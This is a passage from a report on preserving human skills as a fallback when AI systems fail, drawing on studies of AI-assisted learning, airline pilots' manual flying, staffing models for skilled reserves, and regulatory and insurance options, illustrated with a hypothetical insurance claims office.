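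Results from one school don't establish how widely this applies, but the harm can last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning?* describes another study, in which learners who could ask AI for help whenever they liked still lagged behind weeks after training ended. They knew that overusing the help was bad for them but did so anyway.

Experienced workers can also fail to learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

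The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to find faults.

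How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the stronger learners may have chosen the better methods.

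The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered a month later. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents because they don't have to think about what to ask. In the claims office, a veteran handler might similarly never learn to decide claims under a kind of policy that the insurer introduced after the AI took over.

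AI doesn't always prevent learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who had trained with a polyp detector later did better on their own than those who had trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so it is weak evidence. But a tool that points at a polyp may teach a learner what to look for, unlike a chatbot that solves a student's equation for them.

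Some poor performance after AI use may come more from reduced effort than from missing knowledge. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report that AI help makes people less persistent and worse at working alone. Someone who gives up early may still have the skill, so the drop in persistence looks more like reliance than a failure to learn.

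Testers also have to make sure that people aren't using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25 per cent did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The education think tank FutureEd describes a similar problem with college placement tests. After ChatGPT's release, students who took them unsupervised spent much less time on word problems. If the claims office lets handlers take a test at home, their scores may reflect a chatbot's work instead of their own.

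### Whether skill returns when the AI goes

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that withdrawing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced. An organisation may lack skilled staff, and the staff it has may have lost unwritten knowledge and confidence in their own decisions. Frimpong cites a 2018 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which an organisation dropped an automated system and discovered which skills its staff had lost. The study is evidence that this can happen, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

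Frimpong's own examples provide little evidence about skill. One is an algorithm that Dutch tax officials used to detect childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and compensation was still incomplete after the system was no longer in use. The other is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool affected recruiters' later judgement.

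The general claim therefore rests mostly on argument, though it is reasonable, because switching off an AI system doesn't teach anyone a skill. That doesn't mean people always need retraining. The Norwegian doctors found about as many polyps after they stopped using the AI as before they started, so they had either lost no skill or regained it through ordinary work. Recruits who never had the skill cannot regain it this way.

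Old records can also slow the recovery. Frimpong warns that an AI system's classifications stay in an organisation's files, where people may treat them as correct. If recruits at the claims office learn from last year's decisions, they may copy the AI's mistakes. The office should label the decisions that people made without AI and use those to train recruits.

### When lost skill does not matter

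Losing a human skill may seem unimportant if AI does the job better. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 per cent with GPT-4's help and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Models have improved greatly since then. On tasks like this, relying on doctors' unaided judgement when the AI is working could harm patients.

But an AI system that outperforms people may still stop working. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an AI system's capability, how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, how often it works. Suppose the claims office's AI gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, handlers who have kept in practice get 3 per cent wrong, and handlers who are out of practice get 10 per cent wrong. The AI should decide claims on an ordinary day. But over a ten-day outage, handlers deciding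 300 claims a day would make 90 mistakes in total if they had kept in practice and 300 if they had not.

Lost skill also makes it harder to deal with silent degradation. If the AI's error rate rose to 5 per cent, handlers who had kept in practice would do better, and the office should switch to them. If the handlers were out of practice, switching would make sense only once the AI's error rate passed 10 per cent, because until then they would do worse than the faulty AI.

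The handlers would also be less likely to notice the fault. Each week they decide 250 claims themselves to check the AI, and they would get about 25 of these wrong. The AI would normally get 5 wrong, and 12 or 13 when faulty. Most disagreements would come from the handlers' mistakes, and somebody with better judgement would have to work out which decision was right in each case.

An organisation can let its staff lose a skill if the work can wait, or if another system could do it and would not fail at the same time as the AI. The organisation must also be able to detect wrong answers without the skill, and staff must not need it to learn other skills. A claims office can let its staff lose the ability to add up repair bills by hand, because a spare calculator can do the sum and check it. It still needs staff who can judge whether a bill is inflated, both to check the AI and to do the work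 if the AI fails.

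## How airlines keep pilots able to fly by hand

Airlines have faced the problem of pilots losing skills they rarely use for decades. Automation does most of the flying, but the crew must be able to take over within seconds. Senior officials at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimated that automation is used for 90 per cent of flying time, but no industry-wide analysis supported that figure, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Simulator studies suggest that pilots retain the ability to steer an aircraft better than the ability to work out where it is and what has gone wrong. The main US rule on recent practice does little to maintain those weaker skills.

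### What flying by hand involves

Pilots can switch off several systems separately, and each leaves them with a different job:

| System | What it does | What the pilot does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Autothrottle | Sets engine power | Moves the thrust levers and watches the speed |
| Autopilot | Moves the flight controls | Steers with a control yoke or side-stick |
| Flight director | Shows on a display which way to steer | Works out each correction from the basic instruments |
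| Flight management computer | Stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it | Tunes radio beacons, keeps track of position and decides what comes next |
| Crew alerting system | Identifies failures and recommends a response | Compares instruments to find the faulty one |

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance circular for airlines, defines manual flight as any flying in which the pilot physically controls the aircraft's attitude or thrust, even if other systems are on. This includes steering where the flight director points, as well as the harder task of working out where to steer with the flight director off, which pilots call "raw data" flying.

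Airlines sometimes rank combinations of automatic and manual control as levels of automation, from fully automatic to fully manual. The FAA advises against rigid levels because a crew can choose almost any combination, such as keeping the autopilot on while setting the thrust by hand. It recommends that pilots practise several combinations.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. All had learned raw-data flying thoroughly, but only two still sometimes practised it. Eleven sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. None still practised navigating by radio beacon alone.

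The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. A second pilot carried out their orders but offered no advice. The researchers counted only large errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed:

| Task | Automation | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Holding speed on arrival | Autopilot, flight director and autothrottle | 4 of 48 |
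| Holding speed on arrival | Flight director and autothrottle | 11 of 48 |
| Holding speed on arrival | None of the three | 7 of 48 |
| Holding speed on a missed approach | Flight director and autothrottle | 2 of 32 |
| Holding speed on a missed approach | None of the three | 12 of 32 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | No flight management computer | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for breaking off the landing | No flight management computer | 7 of 16 |
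| Flying the published heading afterwards | No flight management computer | 6 of 16 |

The differences on arrival could be due to chance. Hand control suffered clearly only on the missed approach, when a lot happens quickly. Navigation was worse, and only one pilot completed that part of the test without a significant error. Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out their position and decide what to do next. Four read out a lower altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

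Casner and colleagues also switched off the alerts and made instruments fail. When a pilot's altimeter gave false readings, all 16 noticed that something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed indicator failed, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight set it off at least four times. Those who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

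Pilots whose minds wandered more during the test made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve these skills by closely following what the automation does, although attentive pilots may simply be better navigators. The sample was also small. If 7 of 16 pilots misjudge a point on the route, the true rate among such pilots could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent. The researchers had no earlier results for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill any of them had lost.

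Two other studies report less favourable results for hand control. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a raw-data approach and measured how far they strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school did. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, likewise found that recent hand flying mattered more than long-term experience, particularly for controlling airspeed. An examiner judged that a significant proportion of the pilots in that study flew poorly.

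These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies set different standards. A pilot who is 9 knots off on every approach makes no speed errors by Casner and colleagues' count, but in a study that measures average deviation, that pilot would score much worse than one who is 2 knots off. Pilots who lack practice seem to fly less precisely by hand but usually stay within safe limits until the workload rises. Casner and colleagues had no group of well-practised pilots for comparison. The long-haul and short-haul pilots may have differed in ways other than practice, such as age or fatigue.

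Pilots may also be poor judges of their own skill. The Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, the 30 pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5, depending on the manoeuvre, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required. Many may have been practising with the flight director on, which Casner and colleagues think is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp.

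### Asiana Airlines flight 214

In July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of a runway at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew did not properly understand the aircraft's automation, let the airspeed drop because they monitored it poorly, and did not respond properly when they needed to abort the landing. The Office of Inspector General cites the crash as an example of how pilots who usually rely on automation can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they switch to manual flying.

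All three findings are about understanding, attention or decisions, so practice at steering might not have been enough to prevent the crash. A crew taking over needs to know what the automation has been doing and which parts of it are still on. In its 2022 circular, the FAA therefore asks airlines to train pilots to recognise when a system has engaged in the wrong mode or switched itself off, and to take control.

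### How the regulator responded

In January 2013, six months before the crash, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned airlines that manual handling errors had increased. It encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. A European safety bulletin that April also noted that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual skills. Neither document required airlines to change anything.

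In November 2013 the FAA published a binding rule that added hand-flown exercises to simulator training, including arrivals, departures, slow flight and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. The FAA gave airlines until March 2019 to comply.

When the Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines for its 2016 audit, it found that the FAA had no way of knowing how often pilots flew by hand. Only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend on manual skills. One pilot who conducted official evaluations said most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake. Passing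 the evaluation might therefore show little about how well a pilot could fly by hand.

The FAA agreed that it needed standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual training, and pointed to its 2013 rule. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. In May 2017 the FAA issued another alert asking airlines to encourage hand flying both in training and on ordinary flights (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). It also wrote a questionnaire, the *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask airlines what they had done about the alert.

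The 2022 circular goes further, saying that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually and that airlines should encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. It warns that pilots know the standard test exercises too well for the results to show their true skill. It therefore advises airlines to add surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director or automatic thrust. It also says that a test of a mechanical failure should continue until landing, because stopping once the pilot has stabilised the aircraft leaves out the diagnosis, the checklists and the approach. The FAA lists the circular as active, but it is advice, and airlines can meet the law in other ways.

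### What three landings in 90 days secure

As of July 2026, the eCFR's *Pilot qualification* rule requires US airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they are to fly. They can do all of them in a sufficiently realistic simulator. Pilots who don't meet this requirement must make three more of each under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach in the poorest visibility the airline is authorised to land in.

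The rule prevents a pilot from going many months without a landing. This matters most for relief pilots on long flights, who may rarely land the plane themselves. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* reports that these pilots routinely meet the landing requirement in a simulator.

The airline rule requires very little hand flying, however. Suppose a pilot flies by hand for three minutes after each take-off and three minutes before each landing. The three take-offs and three landings required every 90 days would then add up to 18 minutes. Pilots in Casner and colleagues' study averaged 623 flying hours a year, or about 154 hours in 90 days, so the minimum would be 0.2 per cent of their flying. The airline rule is also worded more loosely than the eCFR's *Pilot qualifications* rule for charter flights, because it doesn't include the requirement that a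 captain carrying passengers must have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

Three ordinary take-offs and landings also give pilots little practice in the skills that were weakest in the simulator. A pilot can meet the requirement without navigating by beacon, diagnosing a false instrument reading or flying an arrival on raw data, so airlines have to cover those skills in separate training.

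A larger quota may not be an improvement. In 2016, an advisory committee of industry and government experts adopted the FAA's *Recommendation 16-9*, which advised airlines against targets such as ten hours of manual flying a month. The committee knew of no evidence for any particular figure. The 2022 circular repeats the advice but allows a quota based on scientific evidence.

### Practising on passenger flights or in simulators

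Hand-flying practice on passenger flights exposes pilots to real weather and traffic without requiring extra flights. The main drawback is that a pilot who is steering has less attention for other tasks. Opportunities to practice are also shrinking. Above 29,000 feet, where aircraft fly closer together vertically, airlines must use the autopilot to maintain separation. By 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-guided procedures that rely on automation.

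Practice on live flights can also cause accidents. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England in fairly calm weather. The crew chose to fly the approach by hand with the flight director on. They had not selected the mode that would have prompted them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. They then turned the flight director off and continued on raw instrument data. The pilot could not hold a steady approach, the speed dropped too far, and the tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. Official investigators named the pilot's inadequate manual flying skill as a significant contributory factor.

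The crew had turned off another aid when the approach was already going wrong. The pilots who most need practice are also most likely to get into trouble while practising, so an airline should restore their skills in a simulator before encouraging them to fly by hand with passengers on board. The advisory committee recommended a formal risk assessment of live practice and wanted captains to decide case by case whether to allow it, based on weather, fatigue, traffic and the crew's experience.

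In a simulator, pilots can practise stalls, engine failures and false airspeed readings without endangering anyone, and an instructor can stop the exercise to explain. But the airline has to take the pilots off the flying schedule and pay for the instructor and the simulator. The committee considered simpler training devices suitable for practising some manual handling, but US rules require a full simulator for exercises such as complete stalls and bounced landings. Casner and colleagues think computer-based simulators could preserve navigation and fault-finding skills.

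Pilots often know what is coming in simulator training, and this is its weakness. The Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study that compared the scripted emergencies common in airline training with less predictable versions. The study found that what pilots learned from the scripted emergencies might not carry over well to real flights.

The two kinds of practice therefore work best together, with simulators for emergencies and quiet passenger flights for routine handling. Long-haul pilots may need a third option because they make so few landings. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting them fly short-haul routes as well, or switch between long-haul and short-haul flying more often.

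### What transfers to work with AI

The claims office could copy the way pilots switch off one system at a time. On some days, a handler might value the damage without the AI but let it find the policy and draft the letter. On others, the handler would do everything from opening the claim to approving the payment. Doing a full claim occasionally is important because the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study could do the separate steps but lost track of where they were in the sequence.

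Counting the claims each handler decides without AI would keep the office from repeating the FAA's mistake of encouraging practice without knowing whether any takes place. Recent practice may be a better guide than years of service for choosing standby staff. The office's tests should include some unannounced faults, such as a policy record with the wrong limit, to show whether handlers check a second source.

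Other features of flying are harder to reproduce. Every airliner already carries pilots, and FAA rules generally keep the autopilot off until the aircraft has climbed to 500 feet, so some hand flying happens on every trip at no extra staffing cost. An automated claims office has no built-in need for anyone to decide a claim unaided, so managers have to set aside time for this practice and protect it when they are short of staff. One pilot can also fly the whole aircraft by hand, whereas the office's handlers can decide only 300 of the day's 1,000 claims, and practice keeps them competent without making up for the shortage of handlers.

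Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand control applies only to pilots who mastered it before they came to rely on automation. Handlers who have only ever worked with AI would therefore need full training before occasional practice would help much. Rusty handlers do have more time than a flight crew, since they can put a doubtful claim aside and ask a colleague, while a pilot whose airspeed readings have failed has to keep flying while working out why.

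## How many skilled people to keep, and who pays

The claims office also has to decide how many skilled handlers to keep. A reserve of people who have other jobs can cost surprisingly little. But economic models suggest that many employers will keep too few people in reserve, because they pay for the reserve while customers, workers and rival firms share the benefit.

### Sizing the reserve

The office plans to decide 400 claims a day by hand during an outage. At 20 claims each, that takes 20 people. Suppose everyone who can do this work has moved to other jobs in the company, and on average 60 per cent of them could come at short notice. The office then needs 34 people on its call list (20 ÷ 0.6, rounded up).

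Because 60 per cent is an average, a list of 34 people will sometimes fall short. If each person's availability is independent of the others', at least 20 would turn up in only about 63 per cent of outages. A list of 42 raises that to about 96 per cent, although a storm or a flu outbreak could still keep many of them away at once.

If the AI is gone for longer, the list also shrinks before replacements are ready. Under Gan and Gan's rule for reserves of skill, the office has to start with 47 people if the list loses 10 per cent of its capacity each period and recruits first count four periods after the AI stops. Over the next three periods, the list's capacity will fall to the equivalent of about 42, 38 and then 34 people.

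| Share who can come at short notice | Names needed for a short outage | Names needed until recruits count |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 35 |
| 60% | 34 | 47 |
| 40% | 50 | 69 |

Gan and Gan measure the ability to detect errors rather than the number of people, so applying their rule to a staff list is an approximation. The last column matters only for long absences, because a two-day outage is too short for people to resign or forget much. If a regulator bans the AI and new handlers need a year's training, each period lasts three months and the office needs all 47. Deciding claims all day would keep people's skills fresh, so most of the loss would come from people resigning or returning to their own jobs. Trainees already on a course reduce the number needed. If five of them would qualify one period after the AI stopped, the office could start with 42 experienced people.

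Giving 47 people one practice day every two months, roughly in line with research on skill decay, would take 47 × 6 = 282 person-days a year. That is about 1.3 full-time posts, compared with 20 for a dedicated standby team. The saving depends on the insurer having other useful work for these people, and their departments will lose them during an outage. If the handlers who still decide difficult claims could fill ten of the 20 places, the short-outage list for the other ten would need only 17 names.

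The office needs 47 handlers on its list because it has promised a minimum service, which applies however rare interruptions are. Comparing the cost of each handler with the average loss prevented would justify only about 30. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, requiring staff always to be able to detect half of all errors adds nothing to costs when the automated checker is weak, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, the requirement adds about 15 per cent.

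The office can also rely on a less skilled reserve if it accepts more false alarms. In the same illustration, reviewers normally raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound work. If they allow 20 per cent when the best checker fails, their detection rate rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent with no increase in skill. The claims office would then hold up more valid claims for a second look.

### When the office trains no junior staff

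If 10 per cent of the 47 people on the list retire or resign each year and nobody replaces them, the office will have 31 after four years. To keep the list full, the office must train about five new handlers a year, even though the AI now does the easy claims that beginners used to learn on.

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm that fails to maintain its supply of senior staff. Junior staff can become senior only by working on tasks that AI does not cover, and AI covers more tasks each year. In the main simulation, the firm has too few senior staff from 2032 and loses 1.5 per cent of its work by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. The firm sees the savings years before the shortage, so a manager who stops training juniors may look successful for a long time.

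These dates are illustrative. The model assumes that people develop judgement only through unaided practice with real consequences, and that AI displaces this practice. Catrinescu also had to assume how fast firms adopt AI, and has no measurement of how fast AI learns experts' unwritten knowledge.

Hiring data are consistent with the concern but don't prove it. Catrinescu cites US payroll figures for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In June 2026 their employment was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. Entry-level job advertisements fell by 7.5 per cent in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose by 14.7 per cent. But the OECD found that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", and the European Central Bank mainly blames a slower economy.

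A shortage of experts can also make it harder to train new ones. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) points out that apprenticeships depend on experienced people who can teach. These people are valuable even while the AI works. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, AI helps far less with decisions under real uncertainty, such as an unprecedented legal case, and the user's own expertise largely determines whether it helps at all.

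The ability to teach may matter more than slowing skill loss. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a whole population. In the model, how fast people relearn determines whether they can return to working without AI, and how fast they forget determines how easily they become dependent on it. If real workplaces behave this way, an office with little money should first keep a few good teachers and an archive of old claims with known outcomes.

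### Why employers may keep too few

An employer may keep a small reserve of skilled people simply because its AI is good. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works, but when it first fails, staff detect only 21.5 per cent instead of 75.0. Over a long period that includes interruptions, the organisation with the better checker still misses 8.8 per cent of errors rather than 15.0, so a manager who looks only at the average has no reason to object to the smaller reserve. The result depends on the assumption that human skill adds information even while the checker works. If people mattered only during interruptions, a better checker would not by itself reduce the value of their skill.

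The organisation in that example pays for all the harm it causes. If it paid for only 30 per cent, it would keep even less skill. With a checker of middling quality, its staff would then detect 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50 per cent if it paid for all the harm.

Caosun and Aral trace the problem to managers who leave before the damage appears. In their model, a worker's output is

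output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

where u is the share of work done with AI and S is the worker's unaided skill. The AI contributes α whoever uses it, and β measures how much more it contributes in skilled hands. The term with γ lowers the benefit of heavier use, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill gradually settles at the worker's full potential multiplied by 1 − u, so someone who does half of the work with AI eventually keeps half of that potential.

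The paper compares a manager who plans three years ahead with a worker who plans ten years ahead. Both know that skill will fade. The first two rows below come from the paper's illustration. The others are calculated from its formulas with γ = 1, the value that reproduces the published usage figures.

| | Manager chooses | Worker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of work done with AI | 26% | 14% |
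| Long-run skill, as a share of potential | about 75% | about 86% |
| Output just after adoption, compared with no AI | 24% higher | 15% higher |
| Long-run output, compared with no AI | 6% lower | 1% lower |

Even the worker accepts a small long-run loss in exchange for several good years. Caosun and Aral use "augmentation trap" for cases where someone else's choice leaves the worker worse off over a whole career than if the AI had never arrived. Because the manager foresees the loss, a warning about deskilling would not change the manager's decision. The model's key assumption is that using AI always slows the growth of skill, so it does not cover tools that teach. Even under this assumption, two of the five outcomes in the paper leave output higher in the long run. Their examples include data entry, where the lost skill hardly matters, and experienced doctors using diagnostic AI.

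The decision is more complicated when staff can change jobs. Singh and colleagues model workers who are less productive than the AI, so involving them in the work lowers output today, and the only benefit is the skill they build. If the workers cannot leave, the firm builds their skill only so that they can take over when the AI fails. It invests most in the least skilled, who gain the most from each hour, and stops when they are good enough. The firm invests less if the AI is more reliable, because it expects to need the fallback less often. Making the AI more capable without changing how often it fails does not affect the investment.

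If workers can leave, a job that builds skill also attracts recruits, and the firm may prefer to invest in more skilled workers because their extra skill is worth more to other employers and involving them reduces output less. An insurer might therefore train its best handlers and neglect others it would need in a long outage. Rivals can also hire the people it trained. In one numerical example, two identical firms make opposite choices, and the one that builds no skill earns 7.732 per worker while the other earns 7.465. The main model assumes that all firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so they can compete for staff only through the work they offer.

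None of these models has been fitted to records of real outages, so they identify possible causes without showing how common each one is. The causes call for different remedies. For example, making an insurer pay for the losses an outage causes its customers won't help much if its managers expect to leave before the next one.

### Practice rules and the EU AI Act

Firms can correct some of these incentives themselves. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses to how well their staff later work unaided. They also suggest changing the order of work, for example by having junior lawyers draft their own analysis before seeing the AI's. Singh and colleagues report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

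Where firms won't do this, regulators can require practice, as they already do for reactor operators and airline pilots. Gan and Gan propose rules modelled on those for reactor operators. Reviewers would have to check a minimum amount of work without AI, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell behind. The minimum would depend on how many errors the organisation must be able to catch, rather than being a fixed number of hours. Such rules would correct short-sighted management directly, but inspectors would need enough good test cases to know whether people met the standard.

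As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how these people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, so a well-trained overseer could go three years without deciding a case unaided. The articles also don't specify how anyone should verify that overseers could manage during an outage.

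These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The insurance entry in Annex III concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a system that decides home and car claims would probably fall outside both articles.

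The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason was that technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were preparing for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. They could still use the others to explain how overseers should keep their skills.

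### Payments for readiness

A regulator or industry body could pay for a reserve instead of requiring one. Grid operators already pay some power stations to stay ready to restart the network after a blackout. Insurers could fund a similar scheme through a levy, which would pay a yearly fee for each standby claims handler who passes an unannounced test. Without the test, insurers would list many people who can't do the work.

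Such a scheme would reward firms that train people whom other firms later hire. In the example from Singh and colleagues, a reward of 0.267 per worker would close the gap between the two firms, about 3.6 per cent of what the training firm earns. Real gaps could be much larger or smaller.

A shared reserve would help small insurers most. An insurer a tenth the size of the claims office needs two people during an outage. If each person on its list has a 60 per cent chance of being available, it must list six to have about a 96 per cent chance of getting two. Ten such insurers would list 60 people separately, but a shared list of 42 would give the same chance of finding 20 people if all ten lost their AI at once. If no more than two ever lost it at the same time, 11 names would be enough. Insurers that use different AI suppliers could therefore save a lot by sharing, provided that the handlers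 know each other's policies and systems.

### Liability and insurance

Making an organisation pay for the harm it causes removes one reason for keeping too few skilled people, but it does not guarantee a minimum service. In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation with the best checker already bears the full cost of its errors and still keeps little skill.

A promise to pay for mistakes could also reveal which firms have kept their skills. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms whose reports all look equally good because AI writes them. Suppose the claims office hires a contractor that decides claims with AI and promises compensation for the AI errors its staff fail to catch. A contractor with skilled staff expects to pay less often, so it can afford a promise that an unskilled rival can't afford to make.

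The promise is worth no more than the contractor can pay. An insurer can back a larger one, but if it charges skilled and unskilled contractors the same premium, the insured part costs both the same and no longer helps customers tell them apart. Bauer calculates the greatest useful size of the promise for this purpose:

informative capacity = W + (1 + λ) × q × K

Here W is the contractor's own capital, K is the amount the insurer can cover, λ is the margin the insurer adds to its expected losses, and q is the chance that its audit reveals how skilled the contractor's staff are. Suppose W is 1 million, K is 10 million and λ is 20 per cent. Without audits (q = 0), the informative capacity is 1 million, however much cover the contractor buys. With q = 0.5, it is 7 million.

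An insurer could audit training logs, drill records and staff rosters, which customers rarely see, and charge less to contractors that maintain a real fallback. The lower premiums would help pay for the fallback. Without audits, insurance can weaken a contractor's incentive to keep skilled staff, because the insurer bears part of the loss when the contractor fails.

Bauer reports that insurers began selling dedicated AI liability policies in 2025 and 2026, some with limits in the tens of millions. Since January 2026, some general liability policies have excluded generative AI. If Bauer's model is right, more insurance won't by itself preserve more skill. Its key assumption is that audits can measure a firm's ability to catch AI errors. Bauer works for a compliance firm and illustrates the model with assumed values rather than insurers' records.

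### Public spending

Some reserves protect people far beyond an organisation's customers, which is a reason for taxpayers to share the cost. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments tend to spend too little on resilience. They write about the misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, but much of their reasoning also applies to manual fallback.

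Resilience requires legislators to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to warn and help thousands of local organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made this kind of coordination difficult in the United States. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier because the president's administration can act alone, and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that most sides support, such as transparency and audits.

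Manual fallback is also at a political disadvantage because voters notice the cost of idle capacity more readily than an outage that did little harm. Governments could start by funding what many employers need but none wants to pay for alone, such as training places and shared collections of practice cases. Paying for each firm's own reserve staff is harder to justify, because some of the money would go to firms that would have kept those staff anyway.

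### The case against mandates

A legal duty to keep skilled people could add to rules that critics already find excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Firms facing another duty might delay using AI that would serve their customers better.

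Kapoor and Narayanan also demand strong justification for precautionary rules, which restrict people before anyone has shown harm. They object most strongly when a rule burdens people who are not responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. A practice requirement is precautionary, and the conflicting studies of skill loss make it harder to defend. But it would apply to organisations whose own failures would hurt their customers, and a legislature could pass it through the normal process. Their argument therefore counts less against practice requirements than against bans on releasing AI models.

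A uniform rule would also waste money where people are not the best fallback, such as when the work can safely wait. Practice can harm customers if handlers are less accurate than the AI. The reserve's 282 practice days would cover 5,640 claims a year. If handlers get 3 per cent wrong and the AI gets 2 per cent wrong, practising on live claims would cause about 56 extra mistakes a year. The office can avoid most of them by using old files, or by having a senior handler settle any disagreement with the AI before the customer gets an answer.

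These objections are strongest against rules that fix staff numbers or hours. A regulator could instead require a minimum level of service with the AI off and let each firm decide how to provide it. Gan and Gan point out that with such a minimum, nobody has to estimate how likely a rare interruption is. This approach makes most sense for work that cannot wait and whose failure would mainly hurt people outside the firm.

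For the claims office, that might mean only the urgent claims. The office gets 50 of these on an ordinary day. Three people could decide them, so a list of five names would be enough. In a storm that brought 600 a day, the office would need 30 people and a list of 50. The cost of the mandate would therefore depend mostly on whether the regulator wanted the office to be ready for an ordinary day or for a storm.

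## Testing the fallback and deciding when to use it

The office has to test whether 20 of its 42 listed standby handlers could decide 400 claims tomorrow, because the list alone doesn't prove it. It has to start with tests that can't hurt customers and move on to riskier ones as staff pass. It also has to settle in advance what would make it switch the AI off, who may do so, and what must happen before the AI is switched back on.

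### Five kinds of test

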